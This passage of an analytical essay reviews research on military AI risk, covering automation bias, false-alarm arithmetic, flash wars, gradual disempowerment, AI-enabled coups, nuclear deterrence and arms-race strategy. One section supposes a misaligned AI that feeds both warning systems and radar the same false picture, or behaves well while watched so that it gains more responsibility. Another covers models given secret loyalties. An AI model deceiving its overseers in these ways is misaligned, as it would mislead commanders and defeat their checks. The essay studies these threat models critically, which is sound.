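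People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets were about as likely as the public to leave their answers unchanged when the AI was right. Those who did may have distrusted the AI, or just been confident in their first answer.

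Some apparent automation bias is a result of policy. If commanders order their staff to accept a program's recommendations despite a known error rate, the staff are obeying orders, and training them to be sceptical won't help much. Kahn and colleagues think this may explain Israel's use of the Lavender targeting program in Gaza better than automation bias does. They think the early reports that operators had only seconds to check each target are probably wrong, but Messmer repeats the reports that operators had too little time.

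### One false alarm in ten years

Take an invented warning system that raises one false alarm every ten years and detects 99% of attacks. Suppose that attacks come once a century. In an average century the system raises ten false alarms and 0.99 real ones, so the chance that an alarm is real is:

0.99 ÷ (10 + 0.99) ≈ 9%

The system is right on more than 99.9% of days, but about ten of every eleven alarms are false because real attacks are even rarer than its mistakes.

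An operator who always defers to the machine would report every alarm as an attack. If each report led to a counterstrike, the operator would start a mistaken nuclear war after about ten years on average, which is no safer than leaving the machine in charge. An operator who ignored every alarm would avoid those wars but would also miss a real attack. To be useful, the operator needs information the machine doesn't have.

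In 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov doubted that the United States would begin a war with so few, and according to Messmer, he also knew that the system was new and relatively untested. It had mistaken unusual sunlight on clouds for missiles.

His first reason makes a big difference in the invented example. Suppose only one real attack in 50 would involve so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Five missiles are then 25 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack, and the chance that the alarm is real drops from 9% to about 0.4%.

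Petrov received a reprimand for not following protocol, which required him to pass the alarm on. An officer who trusted the system or simply obeyed the rules would have done so, and it is not safe to assume that the next officer will break them too.

A better machine wouldn't remove the need for that judgment. If the hypothetical system raised only one false alarm a century, still only about half of its alarms would be real. The operator would also have less practice at doubting them. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

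An independent check helps more. If a radar confirms 99% of real attacks but only 1% of false alarms, an alarm it confirms is real about 91% of the time, even with the original warning system. This works only if the two systems make unrelated mistakes and there is time to consult the radar.

All these figures depend on how often attacks come, which nobody knows. If they came once a decade, an alarm from the original system would be real about half the time, even without radar. An attack is also more likely in a crisis, so leaders then have better reason to believe an alarm, but also more reason to fear losing their missiles if they wait.

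### Less time to check

Singer says leaders traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons could cut that to less than ten. They can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so warning systems detect them later, even though they aren't much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. Singer says these weapons rely on AI to steer. People under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas anyone suggests. He points out that American officials proposed some of the most dangerous options of the Cuban Missile Crisis in its first days and later dropped them, which they wouldn't have had time to do in ten minutes.

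The competition for speed that Hendrycks and colleagues describe also leaves commanders less time to decide. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that they may accept a recommendation because they can't wait for a detailed analysis. She fears that leaders in a nuclear crisis might feel forced to approve a response before they understand what is happening. Her argument is about incentives, and she doesn't test it.

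Messmer thinks AI in early-warning systems might instead give leaders more time, because it can recognise patterns faster than people. If a program detected an attack three minutes sooner, a leader could spend those minutes checking the warning against other evidence. But depending on its procedures, an army could just as easily use them to prepare a faster counterstrike.

A short warning time also matters less to a country whose forces can survive a first strike. A president with missile submarines at sea can wait to see whether anything explodes and still retaliate. The pressure to launch quickly is greatest on a leader who expects to lose the weapons, or the ability to give orders, within minutes. AI would add to that pressure if it helped attackers find submarines and disrupt communications.

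### Flash wars

The danger is different when software can act without first convincing a person, as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. The defence analyst Paul Scharre is among those who warn of a military version, the "flash war".

In a hypothetical case, one country's drones move closer to a border whenever they detect jamming, and the other country's systems jam any drone that approaches. A small movement toward the border triggers jamming, which draws the drones closer and triggers more jamming. Soon a drone crosses the line at which the other side's defences open fire. Neither government chose to fight, and testing each system alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

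Rival armies can't easily test their AI systems together because each keeps its own secret. Singer expects these systems to first interact directly in a real confrontation, where he thinks miscalculation is almost certain. Trading programs, by contrast, interact every day, so their owners can learn from small failures before a large one happens.

In other ways the comparison with the stock market exaggerates the danger. Trading programs can make thousands of trades in seconds without anyone's approval. Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to get into position, and governments can withhold permission to fire. A drone lost at sea doesn't automatically cause a war, because somebody still has to decide how to respond. The analogy fits cyberattacks and missile defence best, since both can require responses too fast for a person to approve.

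The comparison with the 2010 flash crash may make a military accident seem easier to contain than it would be. Stock exchanges can halt trading for everybody, and they cancelled some of the worst trades after that crash. No one has the same power over two armies. They could agree on a hotline or a rule to pause, but each would need to trust the other to stop, and neither could undo a missile strike.

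### If the machines become far more capable

People who fear loss of control can accept nearly all of this and reply that it describes today's machines. Erskine and Miller discuss only existing technology, so their argument can't show how systems much more capable than today's would fail. Singer predicts that leaders will refuse to delegate nuclear decisions however far the technology advances, but that is hard to know. An AI might also gain influence without being delegated any decisions, as Agent-5 does in the scenario *AI 2027* when it first gains influence over officials just by advising them.

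The usual remedies might also stop working. Training can teach an officer to notice when a program has misclassified an image, but it's much harder to teach someone to tell whether a plan better than any they could have produced has a flaw, and to find it.

A misaligned AI would also change the arithmetic of false alarms, which assumes that the machine's mistakes are accidental and unrelated to the radar's readings. If the AI had access to both the machine and the radar, it could make them agree, and the radar's confirmation would then be no evidence that the alarm was real. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the rival AI systems mislead their commanders in a similar way.

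This reply shows that the ordinary account may be incomplete, but not that it is less likely. False alarms and mistaken shootings have already happened, and with nuclear weapons such an error could become a catastrophe. The scenario of a deceptive AI with access to a country's warning systems depends on several further assumptions. Human error and ordinary faults are the better-supported danger for the machines that armies use now.

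Ordinary military software and misaligned AI call for different precautions. More testing and fewer errors would reduce the risk from ordinary software, provided that operators stayed alert. If a misaligned AI behaved well while people were watching, its flawless test record could persuade an army to give it more responsibility.

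## The case that control erodes slowly, or that the danger comes later

Some writers worry that people will lose control of their governments and armies over many years, perhaps without any malfunction. They don't expect a decisive moment, such as a false alarm that starts a war or a machine that turns on its makers. Others argue that institutions will adopt AI slowly enough to adapt to it, or that even very capable AI would leave nuclear deterrence intact. None of these writers expects a sudden machine takeover, but the first group is still warning of a danger, while the argument about slow adoption is mostly reassuring.

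### Why a state needs its people

Governments serve their people partly because voters can remove them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that states' need for people to work, pay taxes, run offices and fight may matter even more. A government that wants an educated workforce and a willing army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who turn up for work. People hardly notice this protection because no state has ever managed without its people's work.

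If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits, and it would have less reason to keep its citizens productive. Soldiers and police come from the population and can refuse orders, so a government that harms the population too badly risks losing their support. Automated forces would weaken that check, and AI surveillance might let the government stop protests before they began.

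In this account, control can erode without any AI seeking power. A tax office buys better software, an army buys better drones, and each product works as promised. Competition keeps the process going. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 article by MacInnes and others on competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If one country held back, that wouldn't solve the problem, because the most powerful economies might then be the ones whose citizens had the least influence.

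The main historical evidence is the "rentier state", which relies on income such as oil revenue and has little need of taxes, so it can ignore its citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it still taxes its people heavily, so its government never stopped needing them. Oil states are therefore better evidence of how democracy fails to develop than of whether an established democracy would decay once it no longer needed its citizens.

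Kulveit and colleagues describe two levels of severity. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people live comfortably and keep voting, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result, with most of the danger between 2030 and 2040. This figure is his personal judgment, and nobody has the data to calculate one.

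*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armies. Refusing a superior system can look irresponsible to anyone in charge of national security. As AI takes over more of an operation, people find it harder to follow, and their oversight means less. The paper suggests that countries might do well to insist that their *adversaries* keep people in control. A country facing an automated arsenal has good reason to want someone on the other side who can stop it.

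### Forces that cannot refuse

A slow loss of this kind could also make a sudden one easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Its summary names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters, and says established democracies are also at risk. Today such people need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants. The paper considers future AI that beats the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

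Davidson and colleagues identify three risks. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone could give the AI a secret loyalty that inspectors would struggle to find. Or a few people could keep the most useful capabilities for themselves.

A made-up example shows why the loyalty of machines matters. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying an illegal order, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is only about 12% (0.9²⁰). If copies of one AI model run all 20 units instead, and the model also has a 90% chance of obeying, the copies obey or refuse together, so the plotter's chance of success rises to 90%. The real difference is smaller, because commanders watch one another and tend to join whichever side is winning.

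Conversely, a model trained to refuse illegal orders would refuse them in every unit. But it would have to judge what was legal, perhaps within minutes of an attack on the capital, and the government would have to accept weapons that sometimes disobeyed it. It would be hard to write a rule that permitted Petrov's disobedience in 1983 without also permitting disobedience that would lose a war.

Loyal AI could also keep a regime in power for longer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a government that saves a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Unlike human supporters, these copies would not waver or grow old. They add that better surveillance could help catch people plotting a coup. That helps against a disloyal general, but not against a president who already controls the surveillance.

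In a successful coup of this kind, the machines follow their orders exactly, and everyone except the person giving those orders loses nearly all control.

### Inviting AI into decisions about war

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that it makes little sense to speak of control without saying who has it and at what level. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, a government that wants to avoid a war but ends up in one has lost control, even if its software carried out every command.

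According to Chin and colleagues, people stay in control only while they have a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and then act. Earlier weapons changed what an army could do, but AI also affects what it decides to do. Chin and colleagues stress that people are choosing to bring AI into this loop, often because they suspect the other side is doing the same. They doubt that this suspicion is always justified, since companies selling the tools may exaggerate the threat.

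Chin and colleagues' military example is Major General William Taylor, an American commander. In 2025 it emerged that he had been consulting ChatGPT on leadership decisions that affected thousands of soldiers, to help him decide "at the right time". This is habitual delegation on a small scale, and it may have been harmless, since asking a chatbot about leadership is very different from asking it whether to attack. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence yet of AI driving humanity towards war, and they rely on Erskine and Miller's forecast for that danger.

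Chin and colleagues have better evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. In experiments they cite, people who had worked on fractions with an AI assistant solved 57% of the test problems after the researchers took it away without warning, compared with 73% for people who never had one. Officers who planned with AI for years might also become worse at planning without it. A short test of fractions can't show how large that effect would be in trained professionals, but they also cite a study in which doctors became worse at finding growths during bowel examinations after using AI continuously.

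Chin and colleagues define loss of control very broadly. They say that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time, and their cases range from a bad Starbucks advertisement to the end of human self-government. The framework is useful for working out how a particular army might lose control, but it is of little help in judging how likely the worst cases are.

### How anyone would notice

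Relative disempowerment might feel like good government to the people living through it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime and petty corruption could fall while public services improved and the economy grew. Elections would continue, and a general would still sign the orders, though he might no longer be able to explain why the plan was good.

The theory that control erodes slowly is hard to test, because prosperity and regular elections are as consistent with it as with ordinary progress. If someone assumes that every improvement hides a loss of influence, no evidence could count against the theory.

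The theory does make one prediction that could prove wrong, though: states should do less of what people want as they come to need people less. It would count heavily against the theory if a country got most of its tax revenue and policing from AI, yet for a few decades its governments still gave way to protests and left office when they lost elections. But that test can only begin after the country has taken the risk of relying on AI in this way.

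Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could give an earlier warning. They would track the complexity of new laws, the role of AI in the security forces, and AI's share of the economy, counted separately from the shares going to workers and owners. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, so a large and lasting fall would stand out. But it would show only that the economy needed workers less, not that the government had stopped listening to them.

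An army could count how often its officers overrule a program's recommendations. If they almost never do, either the program is excellent or the officers have stopped checking. Planting some bad recommendations and counting how many the officers accept would help tell which.

People have noticed slow dangers and reversed them before. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer, which began to recover after governments banned the chemicals that were destroying it. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful about AI because losing political influence weakens the means people would use to regain it, whereas ozone loss left governments just as able to ban chemicals. Some remedies could also backfire. State support for everyone who loses their job, for example, would make people more dependent on the state at a time when it needs them less.

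Chin and colleagues also describe a more encouraging example, the payments company Klarna. Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and cut its workforce. When service got worse, especially in unusual cases, it started hiring again. Klarna could correct its mistake because it dealt with customers every day and could find new staff. An army may not learn how its automated systems perform in unusual cases until it is at war, and by then the officers who used to do the job may have left.

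*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. History has rarely been that smooth. A financial crash or a frightening accident could stop the process for years and give governments a reason to take back control of decisions. This would be much easier early on, before the state had lost the people who knew how to make those decisions.

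### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see slow change as a reason for calm. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as a separate species, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent.

Their reasoning depends on the gap between an invention and its everyday use. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, building products, and diffusion, in which people first try a product and later adapt their work to it. A language model is an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and a company that has reorganised all its work around such editors has adapted. These stages move at different speeds, so a model's test scores don't show whether a product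 built on it is useful.

Even if a model passes an examination in tactics, it needs secure computers and access to classified information before an army can use it for planning. Officers also need training and rules on who is responsible when the model is wrong. All this can take years, during which people can find faults and set limits.

In a follow-up from May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will not have sudden effects when it reaches some threshold of capability. If they are right, a country two months behind in building the best model isn't in much danger, and the panic that drives the committee in *AI 2027* is a mistake.

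The essay also describes arms races, in which competitors cut corners on safety, as an old problem that is common in many industries and that regulators know how to deal with. But it expressly excludes military AI from its analysis, on the grounds that military AI involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. The case for slow adoption may well hold for armies too, since they are large bureaucracies, but the reassurance about arms races doesn't apply to them, because rival armies have no regulator above them.

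*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, uses another year of evidence to restate some objections that Scott Alexander had already made. It suggests that the essay it replies to may be popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but readers' hopes and fears don't show whether the claim is true. Settling the dispute requires knowing how fast institutions change.

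### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

James Fearon agrees that putting ideas into practice takes time, but his main argument doesn't depend on that. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that the first country with human-level AI, which many people fear could dominate all the others, still couldn't conquer a country with nuclear weapons.

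Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win. He says conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and a weak state that cares enough about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

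AI could change this by making possible a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or a defence that stopped all of them.

A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, then destroy them at about the same moment. Suppose a country has 55 such targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is about 58% (0.99⁵⁵), which leaves a 42% chance that at least one survives and could hit a city. The defender can add decoys, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation. A general can also choose between plans by tossing a coin, and no amount of intelligence would let the attacker predict the result without more information.

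I calculated my figures as if the attack on each target succeeded or failed independently, but a cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons at once. Fearon answers that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now. He also thinks the damage from an attack on communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

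Defence looks even harder to Fearon because a bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. If smugglers can bring in large quantities of drugs, they might bring in a small nuclear device. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. One of Fearon's colleagues suggests that if AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines into lakes such as Superior and Baikal.

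Fearon admits that his argument fails if AI's powers are unlimited, so that it could, for example, brainwash a country's leaders. In that case, he says, nuclear weapons might not even be among the five worst problems. But he thinks people should give reasons for supposing that AI will have such powers. He worries more that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons and help anyone spread distrust.

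If he is right, a country that loses the race keeps its deterrent and has much less reason to panic. But his countermeasures for preserving that deterrent could make an accident more likely. He mentions missiles that need no further contact after launch, and acknowledges the resemblance to *Dr. Strangelove*. Bombs hidden in foreign cities would be no easier to control.

The argument also applies only to states, because deterrence works on leaders who have cities to lose. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own behalf, so he offers no reassurance about misaligned AI.

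### Fast models and slow armies

AI improved quickly in 2026, and Rendall and colleagues think its role in writing code may already be an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. This makes some forecasts look cautious, such as Karl Mueller's. Writing in the same volume as Fearon, he doesn't expect human-level AI before the 2030s, while a few people now maintain that it already exists. But Mueller also assumes that armies and governments would need more than a few years to integrate it widely. Better models don't refute that assumption, because they don't show how quickly institutions can put them to use.

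The delay probably depends on what an army adopts. Fearon's example, a drone swarm, needs factories, but a chatbot needs only a browser, so General Taylor didn't have to wait for a procurement programme. Employers can also order their staff to use software. Chin and colleagues report that Amazon made its AI coding agent mandatory for most of its engineers. In March 2026 its online shop had several failures within days, and internal documents linked them to AI-assisted changes, although Amazon disputed that its tools were at fault. AI advice could spread through a headquarters in the same way, long before autonomous weapons reached the front.

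Peacetime delays may be a poor guide to wartime as well. A government that is losing a war has a strong reason to waive the tests and purchasing rules that had slowed it down. The further models advance beyond those that armies use, the more an army could adopt at once in an emergency, when it would have the least time for testing. Fast progress in 2026 therefore makes slow adoption less reassuring, even though it doesn't show that adoption is fast. The key measure is how long armies take to bring a new model into routine use, and whether that time is getting shorter.

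## The case for winning the race or deterring rivals instead of holding back

People who want to win the race mostly accept that racing is dangerous, but they think losing would be worse. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" human-level AI. Katzke and Futerman quote and argue against this recommendation in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They say it had not yet changed American policy much, because most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. An argument against racing to superintelligence therefore doesn't necessarily apply to buying better drones.

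### Why a pause might be worse

If only the more careful country pauses, the less careful one carries on and sets the pace. A treaty binding both would solve this, but the technology investor Charles Ferguson thinks such treaties are unwise as well as unlikely. He argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that a treaty would need every major power to comply, and that nobody could reliably check whether they had, because software and training data are easy to hide or falsify. Inspections would also give each side a chance to spy on the other's most valuable systems. He thinks the United States and China could still cooperate on narrower aims, such as preventing AI from starting a war by accident.

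Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in his 2024 essay "The Free World Must Prevail". He expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and he fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall. He also thinks racing could make AI safer. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argues that the leader can use part of its lead for safety research, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

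Suppose the necessary safety research takes four months. A country with a six-month lead can do it and still be two months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead ends up two months behind. So the argument requires a large lead and a government willing to use it for safety research. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration is willing, because they say it has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people gave it. They also point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States get that far without attacking.

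Some history supports the idea that the leader can best set the rules. Ferguson credits an American-led system of alliances, treaties and export controls with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and helping to prevent war between nuclear powers. But the United States got little agreement while it alone had the bomb. The Baruch Plan, its 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed, and the main arms treaties with the Soviet Union came after the Soviets had built a large arsenal. A rival may not want to accept the leader's rules until it has caught up.

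### Rules as a handicap

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that treated existing safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned that authoritarian governments were using stolen AI to strengthen their armies and spy services. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said the country would lose to China without it, but the ban never became law. Trump was still presenting AI as a race in September 2026, when he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

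Policy has been less consistent than the rhetoric about winning the race. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and now allows exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the official argument that a country will be more secure if it gives up safety rules and moves faster. He doesn't dispute that AI raises real security problems, but he thinks giving up safety rules fails to solve them, for three reasons.

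One argument is that leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that scrapped its rules to move faster would soon lose the advantage and still have no rules. Another is that good rules may burden companies little or even help them, since companies and investors value predictability. Most of the research he cites on this point concerns environmental regulation. Finally, the dangers that deregulation allows are themselves security problems. He expects cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

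The performance gap figure can support either side. Someone who favors racing could say that even a small delay matters when the gap is only a few months, and research on car emissions can't show whether a safety test would delay a model by two weeks or six months. Abiri's point about security is stronger because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. Being the first to build a model gives no protection if that model helps terrorists make a virus.

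*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) was written for RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the military. Jackson argues that countries should subtract the harm from accidents and misuse when they measure what AI is worth, which makes managing risk part of competing well.

### Drones instead of soldiers

Ferguson's case for automating armies doesn't depend on superintelligence. He thinks the war in Ukraine and the American war with Iran in 2026 show what happens to armies that don't adapt. In his view, the United States should have won the war with Iran but lost because it relied on a few expensive crewed ships and aircraft.

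He gives several reasons for automating:

- No human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day.
- AI already beats people at finding targets and evading defences.
- Only an automated defence could react in time to an attack by 10,000 drones.
- Cheap chips let each drone carry its own AI, so it depends less on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

A weapon without a crew can also be small and disposable, because nobody needs to bring it home.

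He cites more than 800,000 successful Ukrainian drone strikes in 2025 and 180,000 Russian military targets hit in May 2026 alone. By his account, Russia is losing 35,000 soldiers a month and recruiting about 29,000. Under a plan published in December 2025, the Pentagon would raise production to 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026. Several of these figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to present them favourably. The drone figures also include drones steered by people, so they are better evidence for the value of drones than for the value of autonomy.

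Such forces might also deter an attack, though Ferguson writes about protection rather than deterrence. He says "drone walls" of thousands of coordinated machines could have shielded American forces, Gulf infrastructure and shipping during the war with Iran. He would also have put drone factories in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea as a hedge against a Chinese attack on Taiwan. If a drone wall could stop an invasion, a rival might decide not to invade. This is a reasonable argument for defensive weapons, but China makes far more drones than the United States and could use them to attack the walls.

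Machines can spare the soldiers of the country that uses them. Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia, and a drone that does a soldier's job may save that soldier's life. But the other side's soldiers fare worse. Ferguson says that fewer than a third of casualties were fatal early in the war, when artillery and bombs caused most of them, but that drones now cause 70–80% of Russian casualties, and more than half are fatal. If leaders also find it easier to start wars when their own soldiers aren't at risk, as Hendrycks and colleagues feared in 2023, total deaths could rise.

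Ferguson expects AI eventually to plan and manage whole wars. He treats this as something that competition will bring about, and he doesn't explain how people would keep control of such an army. So he agrees with the people he opposes about where competition leads, and differs from them in thinking that a country should get there before its rivals. (He discloses that he is a partner in six AI venture funds and holds shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups. That doesn't make him wrong, but his advice is to spend a great deal more on AI.)

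### Could winning defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence should make anyone who holds them afraid to race. They grant that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this.

If an American project were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might choose a limited attack, by hacking or with conventional weapons, and hope that the United States wouldn't answer with nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this, and think all of them fail:

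- China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race against.
- The project might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and buildings would give it away.
- China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

Better security doesn't solve this problem for the United States. If Chinese spies can steal the models, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the original Manhattan Project, China keeps up with little effort. If they can't, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

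The answer to the first possibility is too quick, because a country might have a motive to race even if its rival isn't trying. It might hope to finish before the rival recognizes the importance of AI. But a congressional commission's public recommendation of a new Manhattan Project is unlikely to help keep the rival unaware.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions, if true, would make losing control of AI more likely and more dangerous, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Its advantage would probably be decisive only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up or interfere, which would also leave safety researchers very little time.

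Even a country that avoided both dangers would face a higher risk of a coup by the few people who controlled the AI. Many Americans want to win so that liberal democracy survives, but its survival would then depend on the goodwill of those people.

The argument works well against Aschenbrenner, whose case depends on an enormous prize. It is much weaker against Ferguson, because the drones he discusses would help an army without giving it an unbeatable advantage. A critic could also reject the argument by denying that the advantage would be decisive, as James Fearon does when he argues that nuclear deterrence would survive. But that critic would also have to give up the main reason to race to superintelligence.

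### Threatening to sabotage the winner

Dan Hendrycks, who helped write the 2023 story about the false alarm, has since proposed a way to stop a race without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project rather than let it succeed. Because each side could do this to the other, neither would try to finish. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

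Under MAIM, a state acts before a rival's AI project succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction, which the name echoes, threatens revenge for an attack that has already happened. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. A state would start with covert sabotage and, if that failed, escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They hope this arrangement would hold for some years, until states could set up a system of inspections.

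Each side would need to know what it must not do and be able to tell whether the other was doing it. The threat would have to be believable, and an attack would have to stay limited.

**The red line.** Hendrycks and his co-authors propose to draw the red line at AI research that runs without people, in which a large number of AI systems design their own successors. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, David Abecassis argues that this is dangerously late because the last stage might go too quickly for anyone to respond. A country could also approach the line in small steps. If AI did 30% of a laboratory's research one year, 50% the next and 70% the year after, a rival would find it hard to say when an attack became justified.

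Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts expect the last stage to take months or years, and that deterrence has never required an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a laboratory could hand its research over to machines without any outward sign.

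AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit. If one in 20 large AI projects were a real attempt to build superintelligence, and spies flagged 90% of the real attempts and 10% of the other projects, only about a third of the flagged projects would be real attempts (0.045 ÷ 0.14). A state that attacked every flagged project would usually hit the wrong target.

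Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with ordinary espionage, which should be easy while laboratories are poorly protected, and to add inspections later. That may work for a while, but it depends on laboratories staying easy to spy on.

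**Believing the threat.** Sabotage may only cause delay. Developers who discover tampering can restore an earlier saved version of the model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis has watched players try espionage, cyberattacks and air strikes in tabletop exercises, and has not yet seen any of them stop AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

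Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND also argue that a country that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, which is about what it would lose if it ignored the threat and the sabotage succeeded. It may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the country carries on. The country would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a much more modest claim than the original one, since countries would still be racing.

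Sabotage might not slow the race overall. If a country two months behind sets the leader back three months and keeps working on its own AI, it moves a month ahead. The former leader then has a reason to sabotage it in turn. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count MAIM as racing, on the grounds that both sides would slow down together, but that is true only if the saboteur also stops developing its own AI.

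Governments may also lack the will to sabotage a rival's AI. Critics including Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that leaders would see the danger early enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers need little encouragement to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres. That is plausible for hacking, but bombing a nuclear power's data centres is a much harder decision that the president would have to make.

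Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this description confuses self-defence with aggression, because the country that seeks total dominance is the aggressor. Whether or not they are right, the victim of an air strike is unlikely to see it as self-defence, which could make the conflict hard to limit.

The risk grows as the attacks escalate. If sabotage of the AI project can't guarantee that it fails, a state has to threaten other things its rival values, and MIRI considers this kind of threat much more likely to lead to war. Better protection has a similar effect. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. The MAIM proposal therefore advises countries not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious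 escalation. A government that believes the project is its most valuable asset would find this advice hard to accept, particularly because weak security also helps thieves.

Hendrycks and Khoja generally reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. They argue that states would attack one another's projects anyway, and that it is better if they do so in small steps, with warnings. This is a good answer if the attacks are coming regardless. But Rendall and colleagues suspect that most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. If so, teaching them to treat a rival's project as an act of war could cause attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

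### Making second place survivable

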